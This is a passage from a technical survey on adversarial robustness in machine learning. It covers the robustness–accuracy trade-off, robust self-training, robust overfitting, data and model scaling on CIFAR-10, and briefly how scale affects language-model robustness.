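For example, suppose the training set contains the integers 0 to 4 without noise, ρ = 0.1, and the learner takes the least curved function that fits. Ordinary training returns the line y = x, which correctly predicts 9 at x = 9 and is off by only 0.1 at the altered points. The robust fit is correct on all five steps, but it is almost flat as it leaves the last step, so it predicts about 4.2 at x = 9.

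Raghunathan and colleagues made each of the first five integers 20 times as likely as any later one, so small training sets often missed the later steps. They tuned the curvature penalty separately for each method and sample size, so a poor choice of penalty does not explain the results. With few examples, robust training had the higher standard error, but the difference shrank as the sample size n grew. By n = 25,000 the training set contained every integer, and robust training had the lower standard error because it also used the correct outputs at points beside each integer, where ordinary training had few examples. Training on random alterations instead of the worst ones caused a similar loss of accuracy in small samples, so the effect does not require an adversary.

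This loss of accuracy occurs only when the robust function is more complex than the one ordinary training finds. When Raghunathan and colleagues made the correct output 0 everywhere, robust training had lower standard error than ordinary training at every sample size, because forcing the same output on neighbouring points averages out some of the noise in the labels. Robust training also reduced standard error on MNIST at ρ = 0.3, especially with small training sets. Tsipras and colleagues had reported a loss of accuracy on MNIST, which Raghunathan and colleagues attribute to an initialization that kept adversarial training from converging.

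On CIFAR-10 they trained networks on subsets of 1,250 to 50,000 images, with radii from 1/255 to 4/255, at most half the usual 8/255. The gap in standard error between adversarial and ordinary training narrowed as the subsets grew. They infer that more images would eliminate it, but this extrapolates beyond the full training set. The gap also did not narrow from the start, since with about 100 images the adversarially trained network could be slightly more accurate than the ordinarily trained one.

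### Why a correctly labelled point can worsen the fit

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) found the same effect in linear regression without noise. The correct output is a weighted sum of the input's coordinates. There are more weights than examples, so many weight vectors fit the training set perfectly, and the learner chooses the shortest one, called the minimum-norm fit.

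Their smallest example has inputs with three coordinates and a single training point. Suppose the coordinates are independent normal variables with mean zero and variances 1, 9 and 1, and the true weights are (1, 0, 1). The adversary may add (1, 1, −1) to an input or subtract it, which leaves the correct output unchanged because 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The training point is the input (0, 0, 1) with output 1.

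Ordinary training returns the weights (0, 0, 1). Robust training must also give output 1 at the altered inputs (1, 1, 0) and (−1, −1, 2). These points are correctly labelled and imply that the first two weights add up to 1, but they do not determine how to divide that total. The shortest vector divides it equally, giving (½, ½, 1). This reduces the error in the first weight from 1 to ½ but raises the error in the second from 0 to ½. The second coordinate has nine times the variance of the first, so an equal error in its weight adds nine times as much to the mean squared error, which rises from 1 to ¼ + 9/4 = 2.5.

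| Method | Weights | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 3.6 |
| Robust training | (½, ½, 1) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Robust self-training | (0.9, 0.1, 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Raghunathan and colleagues give an exact formula for the change. Let r be the part of the true weight vector that the extra points reveal, t the part that remains unknown, and Σ the covariance matrix of the inputs. Ordinary training's standard error minus robust training's is

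rᵀΣr + 2tᵀΣr.

The first term, the gain from learning r, is at least zero. The second can be negative because errors in r and t may partly cancel in the ordinary fit, and correcting only r removes that cancellation. In the example, r = (½, ½, 0) and t = (½, −½, 0), so the terms are 2.5 and −4, and the difference is −1.5.

Extra points cannot increase the standard error if all coordinates are uncorrelated and have the same variance. If every variance in the example were 1, robust training would lower the standard error from 1 to 0.5. Extra points also cannot increase it if the augmented training set determines every weight, as it would here with one more independent example. They can therefore increase the error only when there are more weights than independent constraints, which is consistent with the gap narrowing in larger samples. Raghunathan and colleagues also prove that a large increase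 is possible only if the true weight vector is sufficiently longer than the ordinary fit. The staircase example is similar, because the staircase is far more curved than the line.

### How robust self-training removes the harm

In the example, robust training lowered accuracy because the training data did not show how much the second coordinate varies. Unlabelled inputs would have shown this. Robust self-training uses an ordinary model to predict labels for unlabelled inputs, then trains robustly on those inputs with the predicted labels. Carmon and colleagues used it to obtain robustness from fewer labels, and Raghunathan and colleagues show why it can also protect standard accuracy.

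In the linear version of the method, the learner considers only weight vectors that fit the labelled data and give the same output throughout every perturbation set. Among these, it picks the one whose predictions on unlabelled inputs are closest to those of the ordinary fit. In the example, with θ₁ and θ₂ as the first two weights, it minimizes θ₁² + 9θ₂² subject to θ₁ + θ₂ = 1. The solution is θ₁ = 0.9 and θ₂ = 0.1, which has a standard error of 0.1² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.1.

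This fit provably never has a higher standard error than the ordinary one, and its robust error equals its standard error. To see why the standard error cannot rise, define the squared distance between two weight vectors as the mean squared difference between their predictions. The weight vectors that satisfy the constraints form a flat set that contains the true one, and self-training picks the point in this set nearest to the ordinary fit. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from the ordinary fit to the truth equals the squared distance from the ordinary fit to the chosen point plus the squared distance from the chosen point to the truth. The chosen point is therefore never farther from the truth than the ordinary fit is. In this example, the ordinary fit's squared distance to the truth is 1, the sum of 0.9 to the chosen point and 0.1 from there to the truth.

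The theorem assumes noiseless outputs, unlimited unlabelled data and an adversary who never changes the correct output. These conditions may not hold for photographs and neural networks, so Raghunathan and colleagues also ran experiments on CIFAR-10 at ρ = 8/255, using the 500,000 unlabelled images that Carmon and colleagues collected.

| Training method | Unlabelled images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
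|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial training | none | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | none | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Penalty on changed predictions only | 500,000 | 83.2% | 56.5% |
| Robust self-training with adversarial training | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Without unlabelled images, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy by 7.9 percentage points. Robust self-training, which uses them, reduced the loss to 3.4 points. But the extra images also help ordinary training, so the fairer comparison is with ordinary self-training, which was 4.6 points more accurate than robust self-training at this radius. For small radii, robust self-training had higher standard accuracy than ordinary training on the labelled images alone, at every sample size tested. Its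 improvement over adversarial training was about three times as large with few labelled images as with many.

One row of the table supports the proposed mechanism. A method that used the unlabelled images only to penalize changes in prediction within a perturbation set reached a standard accuracy of just 83.2%. Similarly, in the linear example, the robust fit (½, ½, 1) gives constant output over the perturbation set of every input, labelled or not, but still has an error of 2.5, so the benefit comes from staying close to the ordinary model's predictions.

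Raghunathan and colleagues also tested rotations and shifts, where robust training did not reduce accuracy even without self-training. Training on the worst of ten random alterations of each image gave a standard accuracy of 95.0%, compared with 94.6% for ordinary training, and adding self-training raised it to 95.8%. They leave open whether enough unlabelled data could eliminate the trade-off.

### When more data widen the gap

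*More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) examines how the difference between robust and ordinary training changes with the number of training examples, n. In its main model, given the label y, each coordinate of the input is normal with mean μy and standard deviation σ, and the adversary may change each coordinate by up to ρ. The loss is the negative of the label times the score, and every weight must lie between −1 and 1.

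With this loss, the learner can treat each coordinate separately. Let u be the training average of the coordinate times the label. Ordinary training sets the weight to 1 or −1 according to the sign of u. Robust training does the same if |u| exceeds ρ. Otherwise the attack outweighs the apparent benefit of any non-zero weight, so the best weight is 0. (Chen and colleagues' formula instead gives the weight the wrong sign in this case. Correcting it halves the gap at every n, so their results about when the gap rises and falls still hold.)

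If ρ is below μ, the gap rises at least until

n = max{3/2, 2 ln(1/(1 − ρ/μ))} × (σ/μ)²

and eventually falls to zero. For μ = 1, σ = 2 and ρ = 0.9, the formula guarantees a rise up to 18 examples. With the corrected weights, the gap in loss is 0.03 at one example, peaks at 0.39 at 24 examples, and then falls to 0.31 at 100 and 0.06 at 1,000. The ordinary learner only has to find out that the mean is positive, which takes a few examples. The robust learner has to find out that the mean exceeds 0.9, which takes many more when the true value is 1. The gap widens while the ordinary learner pulls ahead, and narrows as the robust learner catches up.

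The gap widens for longer when features are weak. Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for binary features, apart from small oscillations. When features match the label 51% of the time, as in Nakkiran's easiest task, and ρ = 0.01, the gap widens until the learner has at least 3,700 examples.

If ρ is above μ, the gap keeps widening as data are added, but a shortage of data is no longer the cause. The adversary can cancel the coordinate's signal, so a robust learner should ignore that coordinate, and more data make the learner more likely to do so. The weak features of Tsipras and colleagues are of this kind. Whether the gap closes also depends on how the weights are limited. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues show that when the designer limits each weight separately, as here, the gap closes only if every non-zero mean is at least ρ. If the designer instead limits the sum of the absolute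 weights, the gap closes if the largest mean exceeds ρ, because both learners then put all their weight on the coordinate with that mean.

Chen and colleagues prove that the gap is never negative in their two classification models and conclude that current adversarial training must sacrifice accuracy. The MNIST result and the flat version of the staircase show that this is not true in general. Their own regression experiments with normal inputs are another counterexample, because ordinary training on one example has infinite expected error while the robust fit has finite error. The gap in those experiments then widened with more data, even at ρ = 0.05, partly because the ordinary fit started out so badly.

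### When more data make the robust classifier worse

A gap can widen while both classifiers improve. In *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) asked whether more data can make the robust classifier itself less accurate. They describe three cases for the same Gaussian model and loss. With a weak adversary, the loss falls steadily as n grows. When ρ is just below μ, the loss falls, rises and falls again. When ρ is at or above μ, it rises from some point on. The middle case depends on the faulty formula. With the correct weight of 0, more data always lower the robust classifier's loss when ρ is below μ, but the loss still rises from some point on when ρ is above μ.

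Their simulation with the 0–1 loss does not depend on the formula, and the middle case does occur in it. The hypothesis class consists of thresholds on a line, the learner uses RERM, and the data in the two classes are normally distributed with means +1 and −1 and standard deviation 1. For ρ up to 0.5, the standard error fell with n after the third example. For ρ between 0.7 and 1.0, it rose at first, then fell. For ρ above 1, it kept rising.

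When ρ is below 1, the threshold at 0 is both the most accurate and the most robust, so the temporary rise is an effect of limited data. It probably occurs because good and bad thresholds have similar robust errors. At ρ = 0.9, the threshold at 0 has a robust error of 46%, compared with 50% for a classifier that gives every input the same label. The learner needs about 300 examples before this difference exceeds the sampling error. With fewer examples, RERM may well choose a threshold so far from 0 that its standard error is close to 50%. When ρ is above 1, constant classifiers have the lowest robust error, so more data move the learner towards them.

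Min and colleagues also constructed a problem in which every additional example raises the expected standard error. The problem has 100 positions along a street, each with a positive input at height 0.1 and a negative one at height −0.1, and the adversary can move inputs by up to 0.3. The classifier draws a boundary height at each position and labels everything above it positive. At positions with no training example, the boundary stays at height 0, which is correct for both inputs. A positive training example moves the boundary at its position down to −0.2, so that the attack cannot push the input across it, but this puts the negative input there on the wrong side. As the training set grows from 10 examples to 100, the expected standard error rises from 5% to 32% and the expected robust error falls from 95% to 68%, so the learner is trading accuracy for robustness. This conflict comes from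 the distribution itself, since the adversary can move both inputs at a position to the same point.

In another experiment, with support vector machines on two-dimensional data, the loss on unaltered data rose with n once ρ passed a threshold between 0.5 and 0.7, which is below the class mean of 1 in each coordinate. This loss also depends on the size of the scores, so it can rise without any additional mistakes.

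We cannot use these results to predict whether more data will help with photographs, because nobody knows how the useful features compare with ρ. The results do show that a trend over a limited range of sample sizes is weak evidence about the trend outside that range. The CIFAR-10 gap narrowed over the range that Raghunathan and colleagues tested, as the gap does in the later stage of Chen and colleagues' curve for a weak adversary. But the CIFAR-10 gap may still level off above zero if some features are too weak to survive the attack.

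### When more parameters raise robust error

Enlarging the hypothesis class can also increase robust error. Hassani and Javanmard show this in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (2022) for regression with a two-layer random-features model, which trains only its second layer. They derive an exact formula for the robust error after adversarial training in the limit where the number of examples, the input dimension and the number of parameters grow in proportion to each other. According to the formula, robust error can increase when the model has many more parameters than examples. Because the formula is exact in this limit, the increase cannot come from a loose bound.

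This is compatible with the finding that robust classifiers can need a richer class. We can see how both can hold in the three-coordinate regression example by varying the coordinates that the learner may use while keeping the same training example, adversary and minimum-norm rule.

| Coordinates available | Lowest robust error in the class | Robust error after robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Third | 2 | 2 |
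| First and third | 0 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 2.5 |

With only the third coordinate, no weight fits the altered inputs, and the learner can do no better than predict 0 everywhere. Adding the first coordinate brings the true function into the class, and the altered inputs then determine both weights exactly. Adding the second coordinate cannot lower the approximation error further, but it gives the learner another way to fit the same points, and the minimum-norm rule uses it. The robust error is then higher than with the third coordinate alone, and all of it is estimation error. Robust self-training on the full class reduces it to 0.1, so the error depends on how the learner chooses among the fits as well as on the number of parameters.

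Under the law of robustness, a smooth fit to noisy labels requires many parameters, but having many parameters does not guarantee a smooth fit. The random-features result applies to fewer kinds of networks than its title suggests, because it covers only networks whose first layer stays random, whatever their size. Ordinary training adjusts every layer, so extra units may learn features that remain useful under attack.

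## What happens in experiments when models and datasets grow?

In theory, extra parameters and extra data can each raise or lower robust error, depending on the distribution and the learner. Experimenters have measured both effects in trained networks, mostly on CIFAR-10 with an adversary who can change each pixel value by up to ρ = 8/255. The figures below use that setting unless stated otherwise. As in the earlier experiments, robust accuracy means accuracy against the attacks tried. Most studies since 2020 use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that is also the basis of the public leaderboard RobustBench.

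### Small networks and strong attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), an early study of model size, compared image classifiers from half to twice the usual size. With ordinary training, robustness peaked at an intermediate size. Enlarging the hypothesis class helped more reliably with adversarial training, where robustness kept rising up to the largest size tested, with some exceptions for multi-step attacks.

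In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started with an MNIST network that had only two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and repeatedly doubled its size. They trained the networks at ρ = 0.3 against projected gradient descent (PGD), the multi-step attack that Schmidt and colleagues also used. The smallest networks gave every image the same label, even though ordinary training of the same networks produced accurate classifiers. As the networks grew, the loss on attacked training images fell.

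This agrees with the theorems in which robust classifiers must be more complex than accurate ones. But the experiment cannot show whether the class contains no robust classifier or training fails to find one. A constant classifier is wrong on about 90% of MNIST images, and some small network might do better than that under attack even if gradient descent does not find it.

The larger MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained had a standard accuracy of 98.8%. Its robust accuracy was 93.2% against a single run of 40 attack steps and 89.3% against 20 runs of 100 steps. On CIFAR-10, they widened a standard network tenfold and trained it against seven attack steps. Its standard accuracy was 87.3%, and its robust accuracy was 56.1% against a one-step attack and 45.8% against a 20-step attack.

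The choice of attack can reverse a conclusion about how network size affects robustness. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) found that wider networks resisted gradient-based attacks better but were more vulnerable to a stronger optimization-based attack. The paper suggests that larger networks have smaller gradients, which would make gradient-based attacks less effective without making the networks more robust.

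### Robust overfitting

Training for longer on the same images can make a network less robust. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) tested networks throughout adversarial training. Their main CIFAR-10 network trained for 200 epochs, or passes through the training set, and they cut the size of its weight updates by a factor of ten after epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut. It then fell to an average of 48.6% over the last five epochs, even though the robust loss on training images kept improving, a pattern they call robust overfitting.

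The table compares each network at its most robust point with the average over its last five epochs. All four networks trained against PGD.

| Collection and radius | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, final | Standard accuracy, best | Standard accuracy, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ρ = 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ρ = 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-100, ρ = 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
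| ImageNet, ρ = 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

In the first three rows, standard accuracy rose slightly while robust accuracy fell, so anyone monitoring only standard accuracy would have missed the decline. The ImageNet row comes from further training a publicly released network, and its final figures varied a lot from epoch to epoch.

Picking the best epoch by its test results tends to overestimate robust accuracy. Rice and colleagues measured this bias with a smaller network by holding out 1,000 training images and stopping at the epoch that did best on them. The bias was small. Robust accuracy on the test set was 53.1% at that epoch, compared with 53.3% at the epoch with the best test result.

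Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping alone could match nearly all the recent gains from new training algorithms. When they stopped plain adversarial training early, it reached 57.7% robust accuracy, compared with the 56.6% published for TRADES against the same attack. The TRADES result had looked like a large advance over plain adversarial training, but it also came from an early epoch. None of the other remedies for overfitting that they tried, including penalties on the weights and altered copies of the training images, did better by itself than early stopping. Combining early stopping with the 500,000 unlabelled images of Carmon and colleagues did do better, raising the smaller network's robust accuracy to 59.8%.

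The hypothesis class and training set stay fixed during robust overfitting, so the lost accuracy is estimation error, and its size depends on when training stops. Rice and colleagues varied the width of the networks and found that having too many parameters was not the cause. Robust overfitting occurred at every width, but beyond a certain point wider networks were more robust both at their best epoch and at the end of training. This resembles the "double descent" seen in ordinary training, in which test error rises with model size and then falls.

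### More photographs or more parameters

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, compared the effects of data and model size by changing one while holding the other fixed, using networks of 36 million to 267 million parameters. They trained the smallest network ten times on CIFAR-10 alone and ten times with the 500,000 unlabelled images added. The extra images raised standard accuracy from 84.9% to 90.9% and robust accuracy from 50.8% to 58.4%. Robust accuracy varied by only about 0.2 points between runs, so chance does not explain the gain. The runs with extra images also processed about twice as many images in total, but because of robust overfitting, longer training on the original images is unlikely to have had the same effect.

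Model size had a smaller effect. When trained on CIFAR-10 alone, a network with 186 million parameters had a robust accuracy of 52.9%, about 2 points higher than a network with a fifth as many parameters. The arrangement of the parameters also mattered, since a 46-layer network was about 1 point more robust than a wider 28-layer network that took the same time to train.

Additional images helped less as they became less relevant. Gowal and colleagues ranked unlabelled images by how confidently an ordinary classifier assigned them to a CIFAR-10 category and added the highest-ranked ones. Robust accuracy was 57.3% with 200,000 images, 59.1% with 500,000 and 58.9% with a million. The final drop of 0.2 points is no larger than the variation between runs, so although Gowal and colleagues describe the last step as harmful, it is safer to conclude that the second half million images added nothing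 measurable. The theorems about unlabelled data assume that the extra inputs come from D, an assumption that lower-ranked images fit less well.

They also averaged each network's weights over the course of training, which approximates a group of networks with a single one. This added 1.4 points of robust accuracy without extra images and 0.7 points with them. This does not test binomial bagging, because all the averaged weights come from one run on one training set, whereas bagging trains its voters on different subsets.

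Weak attacks could have hidden all of these effects. One of the largest networks in the study, trained with a method called MART, had a robust accuracy of 71.1% against 20 steps of PGD but only 60.6% against the strongest combination of attacks used. That 10.5-point difference is larger than the gain from half a million images, so comparisons between studies that used different attacks are weak evidence about the effects of size or data.

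### Images from a generator

Since 2021, much of the extra data for robust training has come from diffusion models, networks that learn to turn random noise into images like their training images. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) replaced the diffusion model that Rebuffi and colleagues used in 2021 with a newer one and left the rest of the training procedure almost unchanged. Their results and those of Gowal and colleagues allow several comparisons in which one factor changes at a time, or nearly so.

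| What changed | What stayed the same | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 unlabelled photographs added | 36M parameters | 84.9% → 90.9% | 50.8% → 58.4% |
| 186M → 267M parameters | 50,000 original images | 85.6% → 85.3% | 56.9% → 57.2% |
| 36M → 267M parameters | 1M generated images | 91.1% → 92.0% | 63.4% → 65.5% |
| Older → newer generator | 36M parameters, 1M generated images | 87.3% → 91.4% | 60.7% → 64.0% |
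| 1M → 50M generated images | 36M parameters | 91.4% → 92.3% | 64.0% → 67.2% |

Two rows need qualification. The network with 50 million generated images also trained for twice as long and used larger batches. The newer generator produced images of a requested category, whereas Rebuffi and colleagues had to guess the labels of theirs. Better labels may therefore account for part of the newer generator's gain.

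Adding parameters seems to improve robust accuracy more when there are more training images. Increasing the parameter count from 36 million to 267 million added 2.2 points of robust accuracy with 1 million generated images and 3.5 points with 50 million, although the training schedules differed in the second comparison. This matches the textbook prediction that the best richness for a hypothesis class grows with the amount of data.

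The generator learned only from CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training images, so the generator and the classifier together form one learner that receives 50,000 examples from D. Generated images therefore do not increase n as the theory defines it, and a lower bound that holds for every learning algorithm, such as the Gaussian theorem of Schmidt and colleagues, also applies to this combined learner. The gains from generated images show that plain adversarial training was using its 50,000 images inefficiently. Wang and colleagues also report that the generated images eliminated robust overfitting.

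Their results on TinyImageNet, a subset of ImageNet, suggest that new information still has a much larger effect. At ρ = 8/255, a 36-million-parameter network trained without generated images had a standard accuracy of 51.6% and a robust accuracy of 21.6%. A network of the same size trained with a million images from a generator that had seen only TinyImageNet reached 53.6% and 23.4%. When the generator had learned from all of ImageNet, the accuracies were 65.2% and 31.3%. The last two networks trained on the same number of generated images, although the proportion of original images in each batch differed.

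### Fitted scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size and data. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, derived such laws for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They trained eight networks, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million images produced by generators of differing quality. Nearly every run used each image only once, so more training meant more data.

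For images of perfect quality, one of their formulas gives

loss = 6.69/p^0.24 + 9.89/n^0.23 + 0.48,

where n is the number of generated images. The loss combines performance on unaltered and attacked images, as in TRADES. The first term is the cost of having too few parameters, the second is the cost of having too little data, and no amount of either removes the last. The two exponents are small. Halving the first term takes about 18 times as many parameters, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images.

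Image quality also matters. Bartoldson and colleagues measure it by FID, which would be 0 for perfect images and was 1.65 for their best generator. The constant term rises with FID, so worse images limit how well a network can do, however many it trains on. The term is about 0.56 for their best generator.

They estimate robust accuracy from loss as about 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss. For a network with 100 million parameters trained on 100 million images from their best generator, the formulas predict a robust accuracy of about 69.5%. Ten times as many parameters would add 2.6 percentage points, and ten times as many images would add 3.4. Doing both would add 5.9 points and require 100 times as much computation, because computation is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of images. With unlimited parameters and images from this generator, robust accuracy would level off at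 about 84%.

The laws also describe how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between parameters and data. With good images, the two should grow at roughly the same rate. By this standard, Wang and colleagues' network of 267 million parameters was too large for its training set. Bartoldson and colleagues tested the prediction by training a network of 79 million parameters on more images with the same total computation. Its robust accuracy was 71.6%, compared with 70.7% for the larger network, and its standard accuracy was nearly the same (93.1% compared with 93.3%). So when computation is fixed, making the class less rich can increase robustness if the computation saved is used to train on more data.

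Bartoldson and colleagues predict a plateau of just under 90% for images of perfect quality, but this figure depends heavily on extrapolation. The most robust network they trained reached 73.7%, and they estimate that coming close to the plateau would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as that network needed. The prediction also depends on the form of the equation. Another formula they fitted to the same kind of data has a constant of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which corresponds to a plateau of about 87%. The data come from one family of networks and one collection of small photographs, and the researchers call for tests on others.

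A fitted law also describes only the training method that produced its data. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses a diffusion model to generate images and also trains the classifier to align its internal representations of images with the diffusion model's. This consistently improved adversarial training across several datasets and settings, but the 2024 formulas have no term for such an improvement.

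### Whether the trade-off has narrowed

Standard and robust accuracy have risen together on CIFAR-10. The table lists networks that used no real images beyond the original 50,000. Wang and colleagues report the two results from 2021. The last column gives estimates based on Bartoldson and colleagues' compute formula, excluding the compute used to train and run the generator.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training operations |
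|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | 267M | none | 85.3% | 57.2% | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021 | 267M | 1M | 88.5% | 64.2% | 8 × 10¹⁹ |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 267M | 100M | 88.7% | 66.1% | 2 × 10²⁰ |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 267M | 50M | 93.3% | 70.7% | 2 × 10²⁰ |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 366M | 300M | 93.7% | 73.7% | 1.4 × 10²¹ |

Between 2020 and 2024, standard accuracy rose by 8.4 points and robust accuracy by 16.5, while computation grew by a factor of about 70. Computation does not explain all of the improvement. The 2023 network beat the second 2021 network by more than 4 points on both measures with the same number of parameters, fewer generated images and about the same amount of training. The main difference was that its images were better.

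Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that each update in robust training takes about nine times as much compute as an ordinary update to a network of the same size. This is mainly because the learner first has to run a ten-step attack on every image.

Robust training still lowers standard accuracy, but the size of the loss depends on the comparison. The 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues was 7.9 points less accurate than the same network after ordinary training. The 2024 network is only 1.5 points below that ordinary network, but the comparison is unfair because the 2024 network has a different design and trained on far more images. Raghunathan and colleagues reached 96.4% with ordinary training and half a million extra photographs, and Bartoldson and colleagues put the best standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 100%. The 2024 network is 2.7 points below the first figure and roughly 6 points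 below the second. Measuring the loss cleanly would require training the 2024 network on the same images without attacks.

With the network and data fixed, designers still have to choose between robustness and accuracy on unaltered images. Gowal and colleagues compared TRADES with plain adversarial training on their 36-million-parameter network, using early stopping for both. TRADES was about 1 point more robust, with or without extra images, and between 2 and 3 points less accurate on unaltered images. More and better data improved both measures by more than these differences, so the observed trade-off has narrowed but not disappeared. This would be expected if limited data caused much of the loss, but there could still be a smaller trade-off in the distribution itself.

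### Altered images that fool people

Part of the remaining robust error may come from how researchers define it. Bartoldson and colleagues collected the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of their team labelled the altered versions and then the originals. On average, they labelled about 64% of the altered images correctly, an accuracy 25% lower than on the originals. If they had labelled all the other altered images correctly, their accuracy on all 10,000 would be 90.5%, close to the predicted plateau for images of perfect quality.

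They classed 727 of the altered images as invalid because too few labellers recognized the original category. In 39% of these, the attack had made the image look like something else, such as a horse that looks like a dog, and most people made the same mistake as the network. The rest showed nothing clearly recognizable. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%. Under the definition of robust error, calling the altered horse a dog still counts as an error.

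The match between 90.5% and the plateau could be a coincidence, because the 90.5% comes from only three researchers looking at images that fooled one particular network, and the plateau is an extrapolation. The study also doesn't show how high R*, the lowest possible robust error, is for photographs. The attack targeted the network, and an attack aimed at people might have fooled them more often, so their score gives no upper limit on R*.

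It gives no lower limit either. An altered picture of a horse that looks like a dog forces every classifier into an error only if the adversary can also turn a real dog picture into the same image. Yang and colleagues found no two CIFAR-10 images with different labels close enough together for that, so a classifier might be able to tell the altered horse from every real dog even when people cannot.

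Bartoldson and colleagues also showed the 2,629 altered images to GPT-4, a much larger model that can interpret pictures, and it labelled 44% of them correctly. Nobody had designed the alterations to fool GPT-4, so this result does not show that it is more robust than their network.

### Language models

For language models, the evidence is less consistent and doesn't settle whether size by itself helps or hurts robustness. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) summarizes earlier work with mixed results. One study found that larger models were somewhat more robust to a substitution-based attack. Zaremba and colleagues (2025) suggest that letting a model do more computation while it answers can reliably improve robustness. Lin and colleagues (2024), however, found that scaling makes some problems worse.

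*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* also explains why experiments on a handful of models cannot resolve the question. An attacker can use more computation too, and a larger model that resists a weak attack may fail against one that runs for longer. A useful comparison would vary model size, adversarial training and attack effort separately, and check whether added computation helps the defender more than the attacker. Even with a fixed perturbation set, Mądry and colleagues' MNIST image classifier lost 3.9 points of robust accuracy when the attacker used 50 times as many steps. Text has no direct counterpart to a limit of 8/255 per pixel, so we cannot use the scaling laws for CIFAR-10 to predict how much a language model would gain from more parameters or more adversarial training.
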